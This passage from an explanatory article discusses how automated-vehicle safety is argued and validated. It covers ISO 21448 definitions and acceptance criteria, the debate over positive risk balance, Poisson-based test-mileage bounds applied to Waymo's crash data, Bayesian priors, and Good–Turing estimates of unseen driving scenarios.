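Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, and the sum runs over every known combination of the three. In the ice example, the ice contributes at least two terms, one for following too closely and one for a badly planned swerve. The sum is a safe upper bound on the true probability, which it can exceed because it counts an accident twice when two combinations occur together. A developer who finds the bound too coarse can do more work to subtract the overlaps.

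The sum is a bound only if the harm never occurs in any other way, which Putze and colleagues state as an assumption. An unknown triggering condition has no term in the sum. The annex's cruder formula handles this better because its limit on false brakings per kilometre covers every false braking in a road test, including those with causes nobody had thought of. Breaking the risk down by what happens after the behaviour, rather than by what comes before it, therefore keeps unknown triggers in the count.

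### Circular terms and yes-or-no judgments

Limiting a risk requires clear definitions of the terms used to define it. Putze and colleagues find that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. In the standard's diagrams, a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency produce hazardous behaviour, which can lead to a hazard. But the definitions of triggering condition, functional insufficiency and hazard all refer to hazardous behaviour. The circularity also affects the definition of "safety of the intended functionality", which depends on hazards and functional insufficiencies.

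One proposal is to start the definitions from harm. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Triggering conditions and insufficiencies can be defined from these terms, which removes the circularity. The proposal doesn't change ISO's odd definition of the intended functionality as the *specified* functionality, even though a specification can differ from what the engineers intended and from what society wants.

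The standard also takes some terms from ISO 26262 without the necessary changes. Its definition of exposure, for instance, still refers to a "failure mode", but a car that brakes for an overpass has not failed in that sense. The standard defines "risk" in terms of harm to people, yet also applies the word to behaviours, hazards and hazardous events. A developer told that the risk of a hazardous event must be below the acceptance criterion can't be sure whether to compare collisions or near-collisions with it.

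The first screening of hazards causes a more practical problem. ISO 26262 grades severity, exposure and controllability, whereas this screening ignores exposure and checks only whether the other two are zero. A hazard can pass as "controllable in general" even if there is a small chance that somebody loses control. Suppose a car drifts slightly out of its lane once every 1,000 km, and drivers correct the drift in all but one of 10,000 cases. This causes 10⁻⁷ accidents per km, a fifth of the whole allowance in the braking example, yet the behaviour may never receive an acceptance criterion.

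The yes-or-no test for severity, by contrast, is too strict as worded. It requires "no resulting harm", but a hazard is by definition something that can cause harm, so strictly speaking no hazard could pass. Putze and colleagues consider this problem rather theoretical and would change the wording to "no harm in general". They are more concerned that ISO gives no general reason for replacing graded scales with two values.

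The standard also does not require anyone to do a calculation like the one in the braking example. Putze and colleagues contrast this with civil aviation, where guidance sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity and sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the catastrophic ones. But all four of ISO's rationales are quantitative, so a developer who adopts one and specifies a maximum rate of harm has to quantify the remaining risk.

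### Is safer than a human driver safe enough?

Even with clear terms and correct factors, positive risk balance limits only the total risk. The argument for requiring nothing more is that people would die during the wait for a better system. If automated cars were 10% safer than human drivers and replaced them all, about 4,000 fewer people would die on US roads each year, and each year of delay would forgo that reduction. Koopman and Widen describe a bolder version of this argument, which accepts more deaths at first to reach a much safer technology sooner. They object that present road users would bear the added risk for a benefit that may never arrive.

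Their main complaint is that a total can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In Koopman and Widen's hypothetical case, road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. With Koopman's US figures of about 40,000 deaths, including some 7,500 pedestrians, the total would fall to about 20,000, of whom about 15,000 would be pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls. This fleet would also fail MEM, which limits each person's risk, but so would today's traffic.

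Risk can shift from some road users to others without anyone intending it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes an automated car driving between a large truck and a small car. To minimise expected harm, it moves away from the truck and closer to the small car, because hitting the small car would be less severe. If many automated cars do this, owners of small, cheap cars could be in more of the crashes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) suggests that designers can counteract this effect. Overall risk was lowest when its motion planner balanced the risks of all road users instead of considering only the automated vehicle's, though the vehicle's own risk rose slightly.

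Defenders of the average reply that critics demand perfection and would blame the industry for the remaining deaths while ignoring the lives it saved. Koopman denies asking for perfection. In his view, a fleet that does no worse than human drivers on average has done enough on that measure, but it must also meet other constraints, such as obeying traffic rules and not substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group. Doing very well on one constraint can't make up for failing another. He would keep the average as a constraint because a fleet that drove like 18-year-olds might have no specific defect to recall and still make the roads more dangerous.

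Both sides therefore require a positive balance, but they disagree about whether to allow a fleet that achieves it and fails another requirement. In Koopman's most extreme example, deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Keeping that fleet off the road would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a constraint. But a maker could surely correct such a consistent fault, so the choice would be between releasing the cars now and releasing them after a repair. The constraint is hardest to defend when the fault can't be repaired.

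Koopman's criterion also needs a threshold, because the word "substantive" leaves open how large an increase in risk has to be. Analysts can divide road users by age, vehicle, district or clothing, much as they can describe scenarios in ever finer steps, and with enough groups some will show an increase by chance.

Koopman and Widen think a computer driver should be held to the same standard of negligence as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible. They imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps inside. A court would judge a human driver on that one act, regardless of a good record. Nobody, they write, gets "a coupon for one free homicide" for having saved a thousand lives. Someone who judges safety by average outcomes could accept this and still argue that liability for one crash is separate from permission to sell the car. That argument is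 more convincing for rare mistakes than for a car programmed to roll through stop signs, as one manufacturer's cars were before a recall, because the manufacturer chose the illegal behaviour in advance.

The most damaging objection for an engineer may be that "a human driver" has no single level of risk. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. That is as large as the fourfold to fivefold improvement in safety that might make automated vehicles tolerable to people. The average also includes drunk drivers, bad weather and old cars. In *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022) argue that criteria built on national averages often ignore the operational design domain and driver characteristics,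 and show in an example that including them can change the result drastically. Nolte and colleagues find that the EU regulation for Level 4 ties its criteria to the operational design domain, while UN Regulation No. 157 does not.

Comparing an automated vehicle with the average car can also credit the computer driver with safety gains that come from the vehicle's other equipment. If the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, a new car with emergency braking might have 80 with a human driving and 90 with the computer driving. The computer-driven car then has 10% fewer crashes than the average car but more than the same car with a human driver. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature whose early users had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment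 of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines positive risk balance by comparison with a state-of-the-art vehicle under human control, which would largely avoid this problem.

Better data can answer part of the objection. Koopman grants that the industry has made progress towards fair comparisons. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at the robotaxi company Waymo, propose improvements to data sources and reporting. They note that the crash reports companies file with NHTSA lack the distance driven, which an outsider needs to calculate a crash rate.

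Even a correct death rate per mile may be the wrong measure, because cheap robotaxis could draw people away from buses and trains or lead them to travel more. If deaths per mile fell by 10% and people drove 20% further, total deaths would rise by 8%. Koopman therefore wants to count deaths per inhabitant. A reader of his essay replied that extra trips also benefit the people who take them, and that society would not accept a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways just because it reduced crashes. This reply applies the reasoning of ALARP to mobility rather than to equipment such as radars.

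ISO 21448 already requires more than a low average risk. According to Putze and colleagues, clause 7 requires that the remaining risk be below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario could put specific road users at unreasonable risk. The second condition can apply only to scenarios the developer has identified. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer has only the overall rate, which does not show whether pedestrians bear most of the risk.

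## How test driving is turned into a bound on risk

A developer can measure an overall rate without knowing what causes the events. Suppose an emergency brake activates falsely for metal overpasses, one kind of road sign, and something nobody has thought of. If the test cars drive a random sample of the traffic that customers will meet, they come across all three about as often as customers will, so the count of false brakings includes the unknown cause in about the right proportion.

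A developer can count dangerous behaviour only if it shows up in the driving record, and following an icy truck too closely usually doesn't. For hazards like this, the developer can only count collisions or injuries, which are much rarer, so bounding their rate takes more driving.

### The zero-event rule

An annex to ISO 21448 turns the count into a bound with the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the rate is R per kilometre, a car that drives d kilometres has λ = R × d events on average, and the probability of exactly k events is

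P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) ÷ k!

The probability of no event at all is therefore e^(−Rd). A car whose rate lies exactly at the limit A has a chance of e^(−Ad) of finishing the test without an event, and a worse car has a smaller chance. The developer chooses a small probability α that a car at the limit passes by luck, sets e^(−Ad) = α, and solves for the distance:

d = −ln(α) ÷ A

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test cars must drive about three times the average distance the limit allows between events, without a single event. In the braking example, the limit of one collision per 2 million km requires about 6 million km without a collision, and the limit of one false braking per 100,000 km requires about 300,000 km without a false braking.

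If the developer allows one event, the condition becomes e^(−Ad) × (1 + Ad) = α, which at 95% confidence gives Ad ≈ 4.74. The table shows the distances in kilometres.

| Limit | Events allowed | 67% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ per km | 0 | 2.2 million | 6.0 million | 9.2 million |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ per km | 1 | 4.6 million | 9.5 million | 13.3 million |
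| 10⁻⁵ per km | 0 | 110,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ per km | 1 | 230,000 | 470,000 | 660,000 |

The example in the ISO standard uses a confidence level of 67%, according to Betschinske and colleagues, and the standard sets no minimum. At that level, about one in three cars whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass by chance.

The zero-event test is the shortest, but it can fail cars that are much safer than the limit. A car ten times better than the limit averages 0.3 events over the 6 million km and has a 74% chance of passing. In the longer test that allows one event, its chance is 92%. A car only twice as good as the limit is more likely to fail than pass either test, so a maker who wants a high chance of passing has to build a car much safer than the limit requires.

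A developer whose car has one event in the short test might drive on to 9.5 million km and claim to have passed the longer test, which allows one event. This second chance raises the probability that a car exactly at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore insist that the developer fix the rule in advance and start a new test after a failure.

They also warn against reading 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the design is good enough. If a company tested a hundred designs that all lay exactly at the limit, about five would pass, though they would be no safer than the rest. The test controls how often bad designs pass, but the probability that a passing design is bad also depends on the share of tested designs that are bad.

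### The distance for deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to road deaths in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recounts their figures. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95% confidence that test cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

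If automated cars are only 20% safer than human drivers, it takes about 5 billion miles of driving to show that they are safer at all. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 54 with human drivers and 43 with the automated cars. Over a much shorter distance, a 20% gap could easily be due to chance.

The same arithmetic is hard to reconcile with a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, which suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as today's Level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues point out that deriving the Level 3 distance in the same way as the Level 2 distance gives a target that nobody could meet. Both can be right only if road testing is a much smaller part of the safety argument at Level 3. After 300,000 km without a death, for instance, a developer can rule out only death rates above 10⁻⁵ per km, about 1,500 times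 the American average.

### What driverless mileage now bounds

Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxi fleet has driven that distance. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet must have passed 275 million in the first weeks of July. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

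| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Given three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, the Poisson formula gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. This bound covers every cause, including those Waymo has not identified. It may rise a little, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

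The data for individual cities support weaker conclusions. Waymo had no such crash in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its table gives a reduction of 100% for each. The zero-event rule puts the upper bound for Los Angeles at 0.045 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.15. The bound for Austin is 0.14, slightly below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta the fleet has driven only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the data don't rule out that the cars are worse than human drivers there.

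Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles to compare them. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo matches human drivers. The published count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the counted crashes can have been fatal, which bounds the rate of fatal crashes at roughly two and a half times the national death rate. The steep fall in serious crashes makes a rate that high unlikely, but this infers the rate of fatal crashes from that of a broader category.

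The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars with human drivers.

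That last figure is relevant to false braking, since a car that often brakes for no reason should be hit from behind more often. It is reassuring, though less so than the other figures. In Waymo's own breakdown, front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by 48%, the smallest reduction it reports for any crash type, and they now make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes.

Empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and nobody can be hurt inside an empty car. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. If empty cars explained most of the reduction, airbag crashes would have fallen less than injury crashes,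 but they fell by as much.

Kalra and Paddock asked what a maker could demonstrate before its cars went into service, but the 271 million miles come from cars that were already carrying the public. Waymo calls the comparison retrospective and bases each release on a separate safety case. A company releasing its first driverless car today is in the same position as everyone was in 2016, unless it can use evidence from elsewhere.

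### When the assumptions fail

A bound from test driving applies only to traffic like that in the test. If a dangerous event happens only in frost, once per 100,000 km of frost driving, and customers drive 5% of their distance in frost, the overall rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per km, exactly at the limit. A representative test of 6 million km includes 300,000 km in frost, where the developer can expect three events. A test of the same length in a warm country includes no frost, so the car is certain to pass.

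Waymo's comparison has gaps of this kind. The cities it covers get no appreciable snow, and the figures exclude freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data stay on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark comes from the same cities and kinds of road, so the comparison is fair for those conditions, but it gives little support for releasing the car in a city with hard winters.

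The formula also assumes that each kilometre is independent of the others. Test cars that leave the same depot each morning pass the same overpasses, so a car that misreads one of them will brake there repeatedly. Repeating a route therefore adds to the total distance but provides very little evidence about other roads. Suppose false brakings come in bursts of ten, one burst for each misread overpass on a regular route. A car at the limit still has three events on average in the test, but only 0.3 bursts, so the chance of no false braking during the test rises from 5% to 74%.

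The rate may differ from road to road as long as the test has the right mix of roads, but it has to stay constant over time. Traffic changes, and Betschinske and colleagues caution that older recordings may give a developer less information about the roads where a new system will drive.

A maker that updates its cars' software every few weeks never drives hundreds of millions of miles with one version. Waymo pools data from all its releases and defends this as normal practice in studies of safety technology, which often group several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what the service has done to road safety so far. But when the question is whether next month's version is safe, the pooled record is evidence about earlier versions.

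Zhao and colleagues give one argument for treating the rate as constant anyway. If a simple safety mechanism, such as a monitor that stops the car, catches most of the learned components' errors, the rate for the whole car may stay nearly the same when those components change. They call this a first approximation, because retraining also changes which errors the mechanism has to catch.

The 2020 paper recommends extrapolating the trend in a system's past improvement to plan a test programme, but argues against basing safety decisions on such forecasts. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's *disengagements*, the occasions on which a human driver took over.

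### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to shortening the test distance without weakening the claim. They rated each on how well the reduction can be quantified, what might invalidate the result, what is still missing, and how much knowledge of the system's internals it requires. They describe the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main obstacle |
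|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Limits false brakings instead of collisions | Probabilities of harm may depend on the system |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Measures a more frequent precursor | Data from earlier systems may not fit |
| Redundancy | Tests independent channels separately | Channels may share a weakness |
| Lower confidence | Lets more bad cars pass | Hard to justify |
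| Sequential testing | Evaluates the result as data arrive | Little gain for a car without events |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from before the test | No standard way to put that knowledge into numbers |
| High-yield routes | Seeks out difficult roads | No worked-out correction for the bias |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | Result depends on how one measures nearness |
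| Virtual road testing | Replays old recordings through new software | New sensors would have recorded something else |
| Scenario-based testing | Runs chosen scenarios, weighted by frequency | No accepted threshold for coverage |

Splitting a hazardous behaviour into stages can reduce the test driving needed, but the result depends on knowing how often one stage leads to the next. An emergency braking system often predicts a collision that isn't coming, but only some of these false predictions lead to braking. The rate of false braking is the rate of false predictions multiplied by the share that lead to braking. If that share is at most one in 50, a limit of 10⁻⁵ false brakings per km can be met by allowing at most one false prediction per 2,000 km, and 6,000 km without a false prediction would be enough to show this.

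But the developer also has to establish the figure of one in 50. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 150 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. At one false prediction per 2,000 km, the cars have to drive 300,000 km to collect them, which is the distance the method was supposed to save. Combining two results that each have 95% confidence also guarantees only 90% confidence overall. The method can save driving if the developer collects the false predictions by running the new software on recordings from an earlier generation of cars. This requires showing that the old recordings produce the same mix of false predictions as the new car would on the road, which Betschinske and colleagues regard as an open problem.

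Sequential testing, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two hypotheses about the failure rate after every event and stops when one is much more likely than the other. Its error guarantees hold only if both hypotheses are at least as strict as the acceptance criterion. Betschinske and colleagues found that a published application to driver assistance had shorter test distances because it broke this condition. When the condition is met, the shortest successful test at 99% confidence can be shorter than the zero-event rule requires only if the developer accepts that good cars will fail the test more than 92% of the time. The practical benefit of sequential testing is that the developer doesn't have to start again after each event.

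High-yield routes could reduce uneventful test driving, but the results must be weighted to reflect customers' driving. If frost makes up 5% of customers' driving but 50% of the test, each event in frost should count as a tenth of an event. Researchers use this method, called *importance sampling*, in simulations. On real roads, the developer would need to know the ratio between customer and test exposure for every feature that affects the car, and Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had tried this. If the developer hasn't listed the feature that triggers an unknown hazard, the routes could contain far too little of it, and no correction would reveal the shortfall. Developers can safely leave out conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off, but this usually saves less driving.

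Extreme value analysis also uses the ordinary kilometres. The developer records how close the car came to a collision or a false braking at each moment, fits a curve to the closest cases, and extends the curve to the event itself. Åsljung and colleagues estimated collision rates this way. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed far less driving than the zero-event rule, but varied with the measure of closeness and the choices made in fitting the curve. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method very promising.

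Extrapolating from near misses to accidents is less promising for unknown hazards, because the fitted curve describes how common near misses escalate into rare accidents. A brake that works normally for 50,000 km and then reacts to an unfamiliar type of bridge may cause no near misses beforehand.

Replaying recordings deals with part of the software problem, since a developer can run the same drives through each new version. It stops working when the sensors are changed or even just moved on the car. Scenario-based testing replaces most of the driving with simulation. The developer lists the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimates how often each occurs per hour, simulates the car's response, and adds up the expected number of accidents. Like the sum over known causal chains, this total omits anything not on the list, so the result depends on how much of real traffic the list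 covers. That coverage has to be estimated separately, and checking it requires road data, which is why Betschinske and colleagues expect some test driving to remain.

They conclude that no approach is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and that nothing they found can replace road testing. Most of the savings also have a limitation that their four ratings do not capture. These savings mostly come from added knowledge about precursors, frequencies or channels, and this knowledge concerns hazards that somebody has already thought about.

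### What one has to believe beforehand

In Bayesian statistics, the developer states the added knowledge explicitly as a *prior*, a distribution describing how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, and then updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which is the number most people want.

When the test produces no events, the required distance depends heavily on the choice of prior. ISO's formula goes back to a Bayesian derivation by Littlewood and Wright, who initially treated all rates as equally likely, and it gives 6 million km. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also consider neutral, puts more weight on very low rates and cuts the distance to 3.8 million km without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend treating all rates as equally likely until there is a standard way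 to express earlier knowledge.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* spares assessors from having to choose a single prior. Researchers first applied it to systems such as nuclear protection, and Zhao and colleagues, including Lorenzo Strigini, extended it to cars. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example a 90% probability that the car meets its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

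Suppose the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, and the claim is only that it is as safe as they are, with p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If θ is the prior belief in the goal and the cars drive n miles without a death, the worst case gives

confidence = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

A belief of 90% is like having a hundred possible designs, of which 90 just meet the goal. The other ten are barely worse than the claim, which makes them as hard as possible to detect. After 69 million miles, about 89 of the 90 good designs and 4.7 of the ten bad ones would have had no deaths, so 95% of the designs without a death would be good. If only ten of the hundred designs were good, reaching the same 95% would take 476 million miles.

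A prior belief of 50% requires about 273 million miles of test driving, almost the same as the classical 275 million. A prior belief of 95% requires none, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to provide. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make the testing feasible for a developer who already has relatively high confidence in the car.

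The 90% confidence that the vehicle meets the goal is hard to justify. The goal is one death in about 9 billion miles, and confidence in meeting it includes confidence that all the unknown hazardous scenarios together cause fewer deaths than that. Zhao and colleagues propose basing this confidence on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional means, rather than on the learned components. They would also use the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. This approach is sensible for a steering limiter but weaker for a monitor that has to recognise danger on the road, because the monitor may depend on the same perception system that failed.

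However far the cars drive, this prior belief never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal. In the same example, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the classical rule with one event allowed. The increase is so large because the good designs are almost perfect under the least favourable prior for this case, so even one death is strong evidence against having one of them.

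Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much more driving a company needs if it moves its car to a new city, or updates the software, after 69 million miles without a death. If everyone is certain that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one, it needs none. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% it needs 170 million, far more than the first city required, because the strong belief that the car meets the goal applied to the old city and is weaker for the new one.

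A longer clean record in the old city at first reduces the test driving required in the new one, but later increases it. Eventually the record is so good that the most likely explanation is that the old city is unusually easy, which makes the new city look worse by comparison. With 80% belief, the distance required there then grows without limit as the old city's clean record lengthens.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same approach to test scenarios instead of miles. It considers a move from a domain where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are, and assumes the assessor is 90% sure that the new domain is no harder than the old one. In its example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old domain replace about 120 in the new one. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new domain, the assessor's confidence is 84% without the old-domain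 evidence and 90% with it. More scenarios from the old domain would add little.

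## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

Test driving puts an upper limit on how often harm occurs, whatever its cause. A developer can also ask how likely it is that the next situation on the road will be of a type nobody has recorded. A closely related question in ISO 21448, according to Birkemeyer and colleagues, is whether the car will only very rarely meet a scenario that its developers don't know about and that makes it behave dangerously.

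The *missing mass* is the probability that the next observation belongs to a type not yet observed. Statisticians can estimate it even though the data contain no examples of the missing types. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

### Types that occurred once

The *Good–Turing estimator*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of types that occurred exactly once, f₁, by the number of observations, n:

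missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Suppose a fleet records 100,000 scenarios and 40 types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next scenario is a new type is 40 ÷ 100,000, or 4 in 10,000. If the cars meet one scenario per kilometre, they will meet a new type about every 2,500 km.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works by leaving out one observation at a time. If we remove one scenario from the record and treat it as the next one the fleet will meet, it is new only if none of the other 99,999 has the same type, which means that its type occurred exactly once. Repeating this for every scenario gives 40 new types in 100,000 attempts.

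This estimate is slightly too high on average because it measures the missing mass after 99,999 scenarios. Lee and Böhme (2025) give a limit for this bias in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. Here the limit is about 2 in 100,000, a twentieth of the estimate.

Chance causes a larger error, since another fleet on the same roads might have recorded 33 or 48 types that occurred exactly once, instead of 40. The standard error is approximately √(f₁ + 2f₂) ÷ n, where f₂ is the number of types that occurred exactly twice. If f₂ is 20, the standard error is √80 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.9 in 10,000. The upper 95% bound on the missing mass is then 4 + 1.645 × 0.9, or about 5.5 in 10,000.

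This approximation breaks down when the counts are small. If no type occurred once or twice, both the estimate and its error are zero, which is not credible. A safer method is to freeze the list of types halfway through the recording and count the later scenarios whose types are not on it. If there are 33 among the last 50,000, the Poisson formula gives an upper bound of 8.8 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The bound also holds for the full list, because adding types can only reduce the missing mass. If there were none, the zero-event rule would give a bound of 0.6 in 10,000.

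Lee and Böhme also looked for better estimators. They proved that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many types occurred once, twice, three times and so on. Good–Turing is the first term of their formula. Using all the terms removes nearly all the bias, but the result varies too much from sample to sample to be practical. They therefore used a search algorithm to find other combinations of the counts with the smallest estimated error. These estimators had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, and did better in over 93% of runs with at least as many observations as types. That makes the typical error about 11% smaller, which would lower the bound of 5.5 in the example to about 5.3.

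The larger problem is that the scenarios must be independent draws from the traffic customers will meet. If a test car follows the same icy truck for ten minutes, the software may log five scenarios with ice on a truck. The fleet met only one such truck, but the type no longer counts as one that occurred once, so the estimate comes out too low. Hsu cites 2024 work by Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj on sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. A simpler remedy is to count each encounter once.

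Pooling data can also break the assumption of random sampling. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes European projects that let developers search several scenario databases through a single access point, which helps them find scenario types they had missed. But a pool of accident reports and everyday drives is not a random sample of traffic, so f₁ ÷ n would no longer estimate how often customers will meet a new type.

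### What counts as a type

The estimate also depends on how the scenarios are sorted. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, measures how much of a set of recordings a list of scenario categories covers. The recordings were drone footage of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. Software treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in.

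These categories accounted for about 75% of the driving time. In the rest, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list, and often there was no other vehicle at all. Adding one category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise the coverage to 100%. But so would a list with only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, which is de Gelder and colleagues' example of full coverage that can miss important information. False detections of scenarios also raise the figure.

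They then combined the ten categories with 18 tags for the type, position, speed and manoeuvre of the surrounding vehicles. Each of the 180 combinations occurred at least ten times. The rarest category, merging into an occupied lane, occurred 819 times, so the Good–Turing estimate would be zero if the ten categories were used as the types. None of the tags describes the weather or a truck's load.

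Finer types, by contrast, raise the estimate. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) study the total probability of types observed fewer than a set number of times. In recordings from motion sensors worn by two people, they distinguished 14 types by activity alone, 44 after adding sensor tilt, and 78 after adding movement intensity. The share of poorly covered types grew with each step, although the recordings stayed the same. When they divided another set of recordings even more finely, 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five observations, the same figure they found for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

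Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. The evidence is weak because one can get almost any figure by choosing how finely to divide the data. They also computed their results from observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to every type that never occurred and so leave out the missing mass.

The Good–Turing estimate of the combined probability of all types that occurred exactly k times is (k + 1) × fₖ₊₁ ÷ n. In the fleet example, types that occurred once or never have an estimated combined probability of (40 + 2 × 20) ÷ 100,000, or 8 in 10,000. This may be more useful to a developer than the probability of unseen types alone, since a car that has handled a situation once has hardly been tested on it.

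Ideally, two scenarios would share a type only if the car should respond to them in the same way, but the right response can depend on small details. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A list of types made up of "stop sign", "pole" and "pedestrian" would not distinguish the two scenarios.

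### From new situations to harm

The missing mass covers everything not yet seen, whether hazardous or not, but a safety case needs an estimate of the hazardous part. For example, a truck loaded with carousel horses adds as much to the missing mass as an equally rare truck that sheds ice.

In the earlier braking example, the limit was one collision per 2 million km. With one scenario per kilometre and a missing mass of 4 in 10,000, the car would meet about 800 new situations over that distance. If every one ended in a collision, the collision rate would be 800 times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than one in 800 new situations could end in a collision, even if known situations caused none.

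A developer who has no evidence about how the car behaves in new situations has to assume that every one of them causes a collision, and so has to reduce the missing mass to 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the zero-event rule, this takes 6 million scenarios in a row without a new type. At one scenario per kilometre, that is the same distance the collision test required, and driving that far without meeting a new type of scenario is much harder than driving it without a collision. Estimating the missing mass therefore saves driving only if there is separate evidence that the car usually copes with new situations.

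These estimates also leave out severity. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by its consequences, for example 1.0 for a fall and 0.2 for walking, but nobody can weight a type that has not occurred. Koopman compares severe crashes to the grand prize in a lottery with odds of one in 292 million. A record of a million tickets would probably not include that prize, even though it is the most important outcome.

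### Variation within a type

Even a complete list of scenario classes would not show whether the data cover the variation within each class. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) ask separately whether the data contain all classes of scenario, all the variation within a class, and all the variation within a single manoeuvre such as braking. They compare finding all the classes to the problem of unseen species in ecology. Their method addresses only the variation within single manoeuvres, and they leave the other two questions open.

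The researchers took about 2,800 braking manoeuvres from 60 hours of driving by 20 people and described each by its average deceleration, the speed lost and the final speed. They used these three measures to estimate a smooth probability distribution, then estimated how far it was likely to be from the true one. A smaller expected error indicates more complete data.

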